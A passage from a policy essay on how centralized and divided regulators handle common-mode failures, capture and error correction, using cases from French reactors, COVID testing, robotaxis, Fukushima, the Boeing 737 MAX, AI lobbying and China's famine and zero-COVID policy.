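Units can also fail together because they share a supplier. In 2016 the French regulator had EDF check 18 reactors for weak steel in parts that came from two forges. A shared rule can have the same effect if it requires every operator to respond to a problem in the same harmful way.

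Standardization also made the corrosion easier to deal with. Once EDF understood the cracks at one plant, it knew which pipes to check elsewhere, and it could order the same replacement parts for many reactors. Output recovered to 320 terawatt-hours in 2023 and was back at its 2021 level in 2024. Inspections also found the cracks before any pipe broke. A common-mode failure is much less dangerous if someone discovers it in one unit in time to shut down the others, because the country then loses money and electricity but doesn't have an accident.

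### A single test for COVID-19

The United States and South Korea confirmed their first COVID-19 cases about a day apart in January 2020, and both governments authorized their first test on February 4. By mid-March, Korea had tested about 290,000 people, while American laboratories had run about 60,000 tests, according to a Reuters investigation that month. Korea had done roughly thirty times as many tests per person.

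The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed and made the American test and sent it to state and local laboratories. Most couldn't get it to work because one component gave a positive signal even when there was no virus in the sample. The CDC later found both contamination and a design flaw. Federal officials didn't let laboratories leave out the faulty component until February 26.

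Hospitals and universities could have filled the gap with their own tests. Normally they didn't need advance approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the emergency declaration required it, and the FDA relaxed this rule only on February 29. In Seattle, researchers led by Helen Chu already had nasal swabs from a flu study and had asked for permission to test them. They eventually went ahead without it, and on their first day of testing they found an infected teenager who had not traveled, which meant the virus was spreading in the city and the official testing system had missed it.

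At a meeting in Seoul on January 27, Korean officials had asked representatives of about twenty medical companies for tests and promised quick approval. Kogene got the first authorization eight days later, a second company followed on February 12, and more were authorized by the end of the month. The government checked the tests, set the standards and coordinated a network of laboratories, but left development and manufacturing to competing firms.

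The United States has fifty states and thousands of private laboratories, but it failed because everyone had to wait for one agency's kit and another agency's permission. Korea, whose government is much more centralized, avoided depending on one supplier. This is the opposite of what the usual stereotypes would suggest. Korea's use of several suppliers was the kind of redundancy that Landau recommended. They weren't fully independent, since they all worked from the same published information about the virus, but a contaminated batch at one company would not have stopped the others.

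Experience was another important difference. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, infected 186 people in Korea and killed 38. Tests were scarce, and the government afterward created a fast-track process for approving them in an emergency. America had no recent failure of that kind to learn from. Korea was also smaller, and many of its early patients belonged to one church in Daegu, so officials knew where to concentrate testing.

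Approving tests quickly also has risks. In mid-March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without reviewing them first. Over a hundred came onto the market, many of them inaccurate, and in early May the agency started requiring companies to submit their data. Within three months it had made a serious false rejection with one kind of test and many false approvals with another. Korea did better because its officials had the state capacity to review several tests quickly and still check whether they worked.

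Frontier AI could have a similar bottleneck if a government accepts only one official test of whether a model is dangerous.

### Who approves a robotaxi?

Ping, a political economist writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, argues that centralized government helped China move ahead in commercializing robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, while American companies had to seek approval city by city. This overstates how centralized China is and how fragmented America is.

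In China, national ministries set the framework and choose where to run pilots, but city governments issue many of the permits, in stages from testing to paid service. In October 2026, for example, the carmaker XPENG got permission for demonstration rides throughout Guangzhou (Monika, 2026, *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*). In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls, while states mostly decide whether driverless cars may carry passengers. California divides that job between its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and its utilities commission.

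Neither the United States nor China is clearly ahead in robotaxis. Waymo, the largest American operator, has about 4,000 vehicles and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). Its service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, and WeRide had over 2,300 a month later (东方财富网, *Robotaxi双子星三季报*, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go, which has over 1,000 vehicles, had spread to 30 cities by October (杨, *百度Q3财报*, 2026).

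Together, these three Chinese companies have more robotaxis than Waymo, though some of theirs are in the Middle East and Europe. But China has about four times as many people as the United States, so Waymo alone probably has at least twice as many vehicles per resident. The companies also differ in ways that have little to do with regulation. Chinese firms can buy cheap electric cars from a mature local industry, while Waymo has a very rich parent company, Alphabet, and borrowed $5 billion in October.

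### A hundred cars stop at once

On the evening of March 31, 2026, about a hundred Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan, some on major ring roads. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and several human drivers rear-ended other cars, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

According to the same article, the cars all relied on cloud computers, and when they lost the connection, each followed a safety rule and stopped where it was. That may be reasonable for one car, but it is dangerous when a hundred do it together on busy roads. If this account is right, Wuhan had the same kind of failure as the French reactors, but with no time to shut the other cars down safely. American robotaxis have similar weaknesses. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets.

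Chinese regulators responded by suspending new permits across the country. Companies couldn't add robotaxis, start new tests or enter new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Three national agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their own safety. Baidu had to stop its service in Wuhan, but rivals could keep running their existing cars. Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after taxi drivers and other Wuhan residents protested about jobs. A central power to halt a technology can therefore help calm the public as well as prevent accidents.

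Cities began issuing permits again after the review ended in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that each city had to make its own safety assessment first, and that an early permit, issued to Momenta in Shenzhen, covered only tests. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's suburbs by August.

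Wuhan's transport bureau said in early April that it would publish the results of its investigation, but by September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Regulators may know more than the public does. A national standard that was nearly final in June would require a car to handle a lost connection without help from remote staff. The industry ministry had published a draft in February, before the outage, so it had anticipated at least part of the problem. A draft traffic law from August would penalize manufacturers for offenses that their cars commit while driving themselves. Once these rules take effect, they will apply nationwide, which is an advantage of central authority.

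### California suspends Cruise and restricts Waymo

California's supervision has been more open, but it has also made mistakes. In August 2023 the state's utilities commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock. City officials objected, and the fire department had recorded 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work that year, but the city had no veto. Divided authority doesn't help much if the officials with the best information have no say in the decision.

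That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise denied. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. California acted quickly once it knew what had happened, but at first it depended on Cruise for that information.

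In May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones, so the company stopped freeway rides, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed work zone on a freeway near San Francisco. Waymo said this caused no collisions or injuries. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from all California freeways from November 11. The ban will last until Waymo can show that its cars respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

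The fix that allowed Waymo back onto freeways in July was not good enough, but the DMV caught the new failures within days and imposed a narrow restriction. Waymo still gives over half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The public knows what went wrong and what Waymo has to prove, although people learned of the order only when a local newspaper reported it, six days after it took effect.

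The DMV's order had no force in other states. Waymo voluntarily stopped freeway rides there too, but a less cautious company might have carried on. China's freeze had the opposite drawback, because it held back every company after one company's failure. That was a sensible precaution if the other companies' cars had the same weakness as Baidu's, but otherwise it delayed those companies by about three months for little benefit. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because neither Baidu nor the government has explained why Baidu's cars stopped.

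## Is a single central regulator easier to capture?

California was slow to learn what had happened in the Cruise crash because it relied on Cruise's account. Most regulators depend in some way on the companies they oversee, which gives an industry a chance to capture its regulator and make the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Critics of central authority and critics of divided authority each think the system they oppose is easier to capture.

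If one national agency makes the rules, an industry has only one set of officials to win over, and winning them over changes the rules for the whole country. Companies will therefore spend a lot to influence that agency. If they succeed, there may be no stricter regulator elsewhere to make the capture obvious.

The opposite argument goes back at least to James Madison's *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), which warned that one interest can dominate a small society more easily than a large one, because fewer others compete with it. A small agency also has less money and fewer experts, and a large local employer can threaten to leave. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee concluded in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000) that theory alone can't determine which level of government is easier to capture. The answer depends on how well informed voters are, how well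 organized the industry is and how closely contested elections are at each level.

The answer also depends on how many regulators an industry needs to capture. Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has a 10% chance of capturing a national regulator and a 30% chance of capturing each of ten smaller ones, independently. If it needs approval from all ten, its chance of capturing them all is about 1 in 170,000. If one lenient regulator is enough, as it may be for a model released online, the chance is 97%. If each regulator governs only its own territory, the industry will on average capture three of the ten territories, whereas with a national regulator it will capture either the whole country or none of it.

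American banking provides unusually good evidence that smaller regulators are more lenient. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors, found that federal examiners lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners seemed to be more lenient because they worried more about the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. The study found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks, so their leniency may not have been capture.

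*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) examined bills that the American Legislative Exchange Council, a business-backed group, had drafted for state legislators to copy. It found that legislatures with short sessions and few staff relied on these bills more. This suggests that low capacity makes a government easier to influence, whether or not its authority is centralized.

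### How industries influence regulators

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation is usually acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and earns five companies $40 million each. Few customers will notice the rule, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists to defend it.

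Some of Stigler's evidence came from the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits to hold back competition from trucks, while farmers wanted high ones. States with many farm trucks tended to allow heavier trucks, as did states where trucks were less of a threat to railroads. Stigler therefore found private influence in a system where each state set its own rules.

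An industry can also gain influence because its regulator needs information that companies hold, and they can choose which facts to share and how to present them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that splitting this information among several regulators can help, because an official who has only part of it has less to offer a company in return for favors. But splitting it may also leave nobody able to see the whole danger.

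Officials who hope to work for a company later may go easy on it now, or they may be tough on it to show their skill. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found mostly support for the idea that they are tough to show their skill, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Staff moving to industry is therefore weak evidence of capture by itself. It may matter more in frontier AI, where only a few companies employ most of the people who know how to test the strongest models.

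Officials may also come to share an industry's outlook without wanting anything from it. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in a 2014 essay on the financial crisis. Regulators met bankers constantly, respected them and often had similar educations, so they found the bankers' arguments natural. Consumer groups had less money and prestige, and officials met their members less often.

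### What would prove capture?

People often call a regulator captured because they dislike its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Accusers should state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could prove wrong, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest. They should also show that the industry sought this change and that its efforts plausibly caused much of it.

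This standard excludes honest mistakes and policies that help both the industry and the public. Carpenter and Moss also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm.

Some real capture will go unproven under this standard, because companies rarely write down improper intentions and outsiders can seldom read their files. An investigator with legal powers has a better chance of finding proof, which is one reason the inquiry into the Fukushima disaster is so useful.

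### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of about 6 meters, but the tsunami reached about 14 meters.

The Fukushima plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. A parliamentary commission led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of Japan's science council, investigated the disaster. It interviewed more than a thousand people, demanded documents and reported in July 2012.

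The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but didn't order any specific measures. It let the company put off checking whether the plant met newer earthquake guidelines, and it didn't pass on American advice about coping with a loss of power, which might have helped.

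Japan did have a second reviewer, the Nuclear Safety Commission, to check the agency's work. In the early 1990s it considered whether plants should prepare for a long power failure. According to Kurokawa's commission, it asked the power companies to draft the explanation of why such preparation was unnecessary. A second reviewer adds little protection if it takes its reasoning from the industry, just as extra reviewers add little if they all use the same test.

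Kurokawa's commission thought that regulators and companies both feared lawsuits and shutdowns. Regulators who demanded better protection would have implied that existing plants were unsafe, which opponents could have used in court. Officials who had spent years assuring the public that the plants were safe also had reputations to protect. Bribery doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

The commission called the relationship regulatory capture, and its evidence comes close to Carpenter and Moss's standard. It documented weak rules, the industry's efforts to keep them weak and regulators who gave way. A stricter regulator might still not have prevented the disaster. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees, because the seawall that officials would probably have ordered would not have stopped a tsunami so much larger than forecast. One of the four judges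 disagreed, and critics point out that watertight doors or generators on higher ground might have worked.

Fukushima also doesn't show that every central regulator is easy to capture. The agency was dependent because it belonged to a ministry with the opposite goal. A small local agency that promoted its own plant would have had the same conflict.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 1996, Congress formally removed the duty to promote aviation from the core mission of the American aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But the FAA didn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorized some Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing ended up handling 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

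The MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it more powerful during development without properly informing all the relevant FAA officials. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a false sensor reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people.

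That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about fifteen fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to it, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people.

China's regulator ordered its airlines to ground the plane the next morning, noting that both aircraft were new and had crashed soon after takeoff. Indonesia acted the same day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on March 12. That evening, the FAA's acting head said the agency's review had found "no systemic performance issues". Canada and then the United States grounded the plane on March 13, after satellite data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths.

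China grounded the plane before anyone knew the cause of the crashes, while the FAA said that it had waited for evidence. Two similar crashes in five months were probably reason enough to act, because a needless grounding would have meant a few days of canceled flights, whereas another crash could have killed well over a hundred people.

China's aviation regulator was part of a highly centralized state, yet it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the more open American regulator did. The most likely explanation is that it had little reason to protect Boeing. China was developing a competing airliner, the C919, and was in a trade dispute with the United States. These conditions may also help explain why Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023, more than two years after the FAA approved its return. Nobody knows whether China would ground the C919 as quickly.

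Several capable regulators therefore protected the public better than the FAA alone would have. But they had helped much less when the MAX was first approved, because most had relied heavily on the FAA's review. Europe's regulator insisted on a more independent review before letting the plane fly again.

It is harder to say whether Boeing had captured the FAA. In 2020 a House committee blamed Boeing's influence over the agency, and Boeing had lobbied for more delegation, which Congress expanded in 2018. But Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about the software, which they would not have needed to do if the agency had been fully on Boeing's side. The FAA was certainly too dependent on Boeing, which is a problem of state capacity even if it doesn't amount to capture.

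### How AI companies help to regulate themselves

AI regulators may become even more dependent on industry than the FAA was. The lawyer Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues in *Techno-Federalism* (2025) that the United States and China both already rely on technology companies to help regulate AI. Companies fill gaps that central and local governments leave, and they play those governments off against each other.

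Wu describes three methods of capture in the United States: lobbying, writing model laws and norms for governments to adopt, and using the rules of one jurisdiction to escape those of another. Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing employees, is an example of the second. In March 2024 its draft of an AI bill was circulating among California legislators, and wording from the draft also appeared in bills in Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington. States can't test policies independently of one another if the same company writes their bills.

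Some startups fought California's SB 1047 by threatening to move to states with weaker laws. The 2024 bill would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and Wu thinks he wanted to keep AI companies in California, though Newsom also gave other reasons.

In August 2024 the American Bankers Association and 21 state associations instead asked the Treasury to override state AI laws that affected banking. They argued that federal law already covered the subject and that the state rules were "onerous and duplicative". Wu replies that with no comprehensive federal AI law, the override would mostly have removed state rules without replacing them.

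Wu's evidence on China comes largely from courts and online platforms. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao writes its own rules, investigates violations and settles disputes. According to data from the legal scholar Angela Zhang, the Hangzhou Internet Court, in Alibaba's home city, handled about 94% of China's e-commerce cases from 2019 to 2021. It held Taobao liable in 1% of them. In over 98% of cases, it upheld the platforms' rules and enforcement decisions.

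Wu takes this as a sign of local bias and growing deference to companies. That may be right, but the numbers don't prove it. Many of the claims may have been weak, and Taobao may have settled the strong ones before judgment. Courts in many countries also uphold contracts that customers agreed to.

The Chinese state has influence over companies too. By 2023, more than 92% of large companies had Communist Party cells, which can monitor their decisions. Wu accepts that the central government keeps overall control and can suspend or change local experiments. A Chinese company may therefore be able to shape how a city applies a rule, but it is much less likely to defeat a rule that the national leadership cares about.

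Wu makes a good case that companies have influence at every level of both systems. That falls short of proving capture, because Wu doesn't try to show that the rules would have been better for the public without that influence.

### Lobbying for one national rule

American AI companies have a legitimate reason to want one national rule, because complying with fifty different laws is expensive. They may also hope it will be weaker than the strictest state's. A company that wants only uniformity should be willing to accept a strict national law.

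In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. That August, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favor a single national framework. Anthropic later gave $20 million to an opposing group, so AI companies don't all lobby for the same policy. This division makes capture by the whole industry less likely, though a single company could still write rules that suit itself.

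Anthropic had also told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Many safety advocates were therefore surprised on October 16, when Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices.

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. It also reports that the Commerce Department would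 have to persuade a federal court, that no other agency could suspend a model, and that the law would override some state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

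### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

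Critics also objected that evaluators would need no license. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would concentrate the power to block models but divide the work of examining them among companies that depend on developers for business. A developer would need only one lenient evaluator, just as it needs only one permissive jurisdiction to release a model online.

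*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a reply to critics by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that lawmakers had wanted to see how the company's published proposals might look as a bill, and that the thresholds came from California law. He argued that officials could abuse a power to halt models, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He also said the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers, which suggests that the Commerce Department could still have sent its June letter. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

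Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI, objected that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He accepted that the government might abuse this power. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The FAA was in much the same position with Boeing.

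Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on December 7. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he conceded that the section overriding state laws had been too broad and that the company should not have made the document look like a finished bill. He said federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed, and promised to support mandatory testing and audits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he also said he hadn't read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task.

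By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the draft shows an attempt to influence the law but not capture. Anthropic clearly tried to shape the rules. But people who care about safety disagree about how easily a government should be able to block a model, and Congress hasn't passed the draft, so it hasn't changed policy. The public also learned of it in time to object, and the company made concessions.

Anthropic may have had more effect on another proposal. In late October, Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that three senators from both parties had been close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The report relied on unnamed sources. If the report is right, one company helped delay a national rule, although the company may have been holding out for a stronger bill.

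## How do governments find out about their mistakes and reverse them?

Capture is only one reason governments adopt bad policies, since honest regulators make mistakes too. Either way, correcting a policy usually takes four steps: someone notices the problem, the news reaches the people in charge, they accept it, and they change the policy. Tran has a similar list, and adds that people must be able to challenge a decision without suffering for it.

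Governments can fail to correct a mistake at several points. The harm may go unnoticed because it falls on people nobody is counting. Officials may soften bad news because they expect to be blamed for it. Leaders may refuse to accept that a policy has failed because they have staked their reputations on it, and even those who want to change course may lack the votes or a workable alternative. Concentrated authority can speed up the change of policy, but it probably makes it harder to get accurate reports and to get leaders to accept them, since the officials who report problems depend on leaders who don't want to hear about them.

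The table gives rough dates for these steps in three policies that lasted after people had warned against them.

| | China's famine | China's zero-COVID policy | Australia's Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake | The state took too much grain from some regions | Strict lockdowns continued without enough preparation for their end | The state billed welfare recipients for debts they didn't owe |
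| Someone noticed | Early 1959 | Spring 2022 | Late 2014 |
| Leaders heard | July 1959 | By May 2022 | Disputed, but by September 2019 |
| Leaders admitted it | Partly, in January 1962 | Never | November 2019, in court |
| The policy changed | From summer 1960 | December 2022 | November 2019 |

China changed both policies sooner after the first warnings than Australia changed its own, yet the famine killed tens of millions of people. The earlier calculation of how long errors last treated every year of a bad policy as equally harmful, but the harm per year differed greatly between these cases.

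### Patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for a legislature to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, the legislature looks for problems itself by reading documents, holding hearings and inspecting a sample of what an agency does. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to find problems and complain, for example through access to information and the right to sue. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress did little patrolling, which critics called neglect, because it sensibly preferred alarms. Alarms took less of its time and effort and directed its attention to violations that somebody cared about.

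Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Inspectors who check 2,000 decisions at random will find about 20 of the errors. If one victim in ten complains, the complaints will reveal 100. But the inspectors will learn that about 1% of all decisions are wrong, which nobody could work out from the complaints.

Cameron and Gordon (2021) review other weaknesses of alarms in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*. People complain when an agency wrongly refuses them something, but rarely when it wrongly grants it. Authorities stop listening to someone who complains about everything. And if the public can't easily check an accusation, the accused can dismiss it as false. The first weakness matters for AI because a developer whose safe model the government has blocked will object loudly, while the developer of a dangerous model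 that the government has approved has no reason to object. A regulator that relied only on complaints would hear much more about false rejections than about false approvals, at least until someone got hurt.

Autocracies also have ways to find out about their mistakes. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, found that Chinese censors left up many harsh posts about officials but deleted posts that might bring people together to protest. Complaints about a village head can be useful to the central government. But when the central government itself is wrong, it most needs complaints about policies that the top leader has personally endorsed, and those are more dangerous to make.

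### Grain quotas in China's famine

Between 16.5 million and 45 million people died in rural China from 1959 to 1961, more than in any other famine on record. The famine came during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialize the country and organize farmers into communes. Grain production per person fell by about 15% in 1959. But Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculated that after the state took its share of that harvest, rural people still had about 2,300 calories a day on average, roughly a quarter more than they needed for heavy labor. Millions starved because the food was spread unevenly and some places kept far too little.

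Meng and colleagues found that during China's Great Leap famine, death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person. In normal years, the two had no clear relationship. Officials had exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap, so the researchers estimated each province's harvest from its weather, soil, land and rural population instead. They also looked at how many people born in each county in those years were still alive in 1990, and found the same pattern both times.

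Meng and colleagues argue that this happened because the state set grain quotas in advance and couldn't adjust them to the actual harvest. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so they based quotas on crops from two or more years earlier. They also took a larger share from more productive regions, to feed the cities and pay for imported equipment. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two rural regions that each need 100 tons of grain to survive.

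| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 200 | 136 |
| Left after the smaller harvest | 94 | 107 |

When the harvest falls by a fifth, people in the more fertile region go hungry. The two regions together still have 201 tons, just enough for both, but the government doesn't let people move and has banned private trade in food.

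Meng and colleagues estimate that rigid quotas explain 32–43% of the famine deaths. They call this calculation crude, and it covers only the 19 provinces with good enough data. Other causes, such as the zeal of some provincial leaders, may have contributed to the remaining deaths. But zeal doesn't explain the regional pattern, because the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous.

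The government set rigid quotas because it couldn't trust local leaders' harvest reports. Leaders had often under-reported harvests to keep more grain, and during the Great Leap many over-reported them to please their superiors. Quotas fixed in advance didn't depend on the current year's reports, so false reports couldn't distort them, but the government also couldn't respond to accurate ones.

The Chinese government had also damaged its own ability to learn about its mistakes. A political purge that began in 1957 had removed many able officials, including statisticians. About seven men made almost all procurement decisions, and Mao cut their meetings from two a week to six a year. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of famine at a leadership meeting in Lushan. Mao had him dismissed and began a campaign against others who doubted the Great Leap. The harvest that autumn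 was smaller than in 1958, but the state took a share about 28% larger.

Once the leaders decided to act, they could do a lot. From the summer of 1960 they sent workers back to the farms and let families cook and grow some of their own food again. Most of the victims had already died by 1961, when the leaders sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began importing more grain than they exported.

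Meng and colleagues blame the rigidity partly on weak state capacity. China had too few officials, and a message could take weeks to reach a remote farm. A more capable government might have known the size of the 1959 harvest before it collected the quotas. But capacity was only part of the problem, because Peng had warned the top leaders in person months before the collection.

### Would a free press have prevented it?

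The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier essays that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. He pointed out that famines are fairly cheap to prevent, because they usually threaten only a small part of the population and a government can give those people paid work or food. Journalists in a free press tell the government where people are hungry, and the prospect of losing an election gives the government a reason to respond. Independent India, although very poor, had no famine on the scale of China's. Sen often quoted Mao's 1962 remark that without democracy, leaders don't know what is happening below them.

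Critics think Sen's claim depends heavily on what counts as a famine. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin examined food crises in India, Malawi and Niger that killed people despite elections and a fairly free press. During a severe drought in the Indian state of Bihar, officials didn't declare a famine until April 1967, after the February elections, and the elections may have given them a reason to delay. Officially, about 2,400 people starved to death. Estimates of the deaths in Malawi in 2002 range from several hundred to several thousand. These are serious exceptions to Sen's rule, but the Chinese famine killed thousands of times as many people.

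Ireland in the 1840s is a harder case for the argument about the press. British newspapers described the famine there at length, and about a million people died anyway. Few Irish people could vote, and many in London thought large-scale relief would do more harm than good. So newspapers can help with the first two steps of correction without leading to the third.

Sen himself emphasized another limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. A famine makes news, but children who die of diarrhea every year mostly don't, so public pressure led India's government to prevent sudden disasters much more reliably than slow ones. China's government, meanwhile, built basic village clinics without any pressure from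 voters. This is strong evidence that divided, open government protects against some kinds of error much better than others.

### Zero-COVID

China's response to COVID-19 included a failure to report bad news, a great success and a failure to change course. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections straight to Beijing. But in December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept early cases out of the system, according to a March 2020 *New York Times* investigation. Police reprimanded the eye doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the disease, which later killed him.

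China's central government publicly confirmed on January 20, 2020 that the virus spread between people, and locked down Wuhan three days later. It then used mass testing, quarantine and local lockdowns to stop almost every outbreak. By the end of 2021 China had reported fewer than 5,000 deaths, and for most of that time people outside the locked-down areas lived fairly normal lives.

About 350,000 people in the United States had died of COVID-19 by the end of 2020, before most Americans could get a vaccine. The World Health Organization estimated that India, which has about as many people as China, had 4.7 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, roughly ten times its official number of COVID-19 deaths. India's government rejected the estimate, but if it is right, a democracy with a lively press failed to count most of its pandemic deaths. In the first two years of the pandemic,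 China's system avoided far more harm than these two large federations did.

Two changes then weakened the case for zero-COVID. Vaccines made the disease much less deadly, and the Omicron variant, which arrived in late 2021, spread so easily that only very severe lockdowns could stop it. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months under lockdown in the spring of 2022, and some had trouble getting food and medical care.

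That May, the Chinese researcher Jun Cai and colleagues estimated in *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* that letting the virus spread without further protection would kill about 1.55 million people in six months. About three quarters of the dead would be unvaccinated people over 60. Vaccinating them and stocking antiviral drugs could prevent most of the deaths. The study therefore supported keeping the lockdowns a little longer and offered a plan for ending them.

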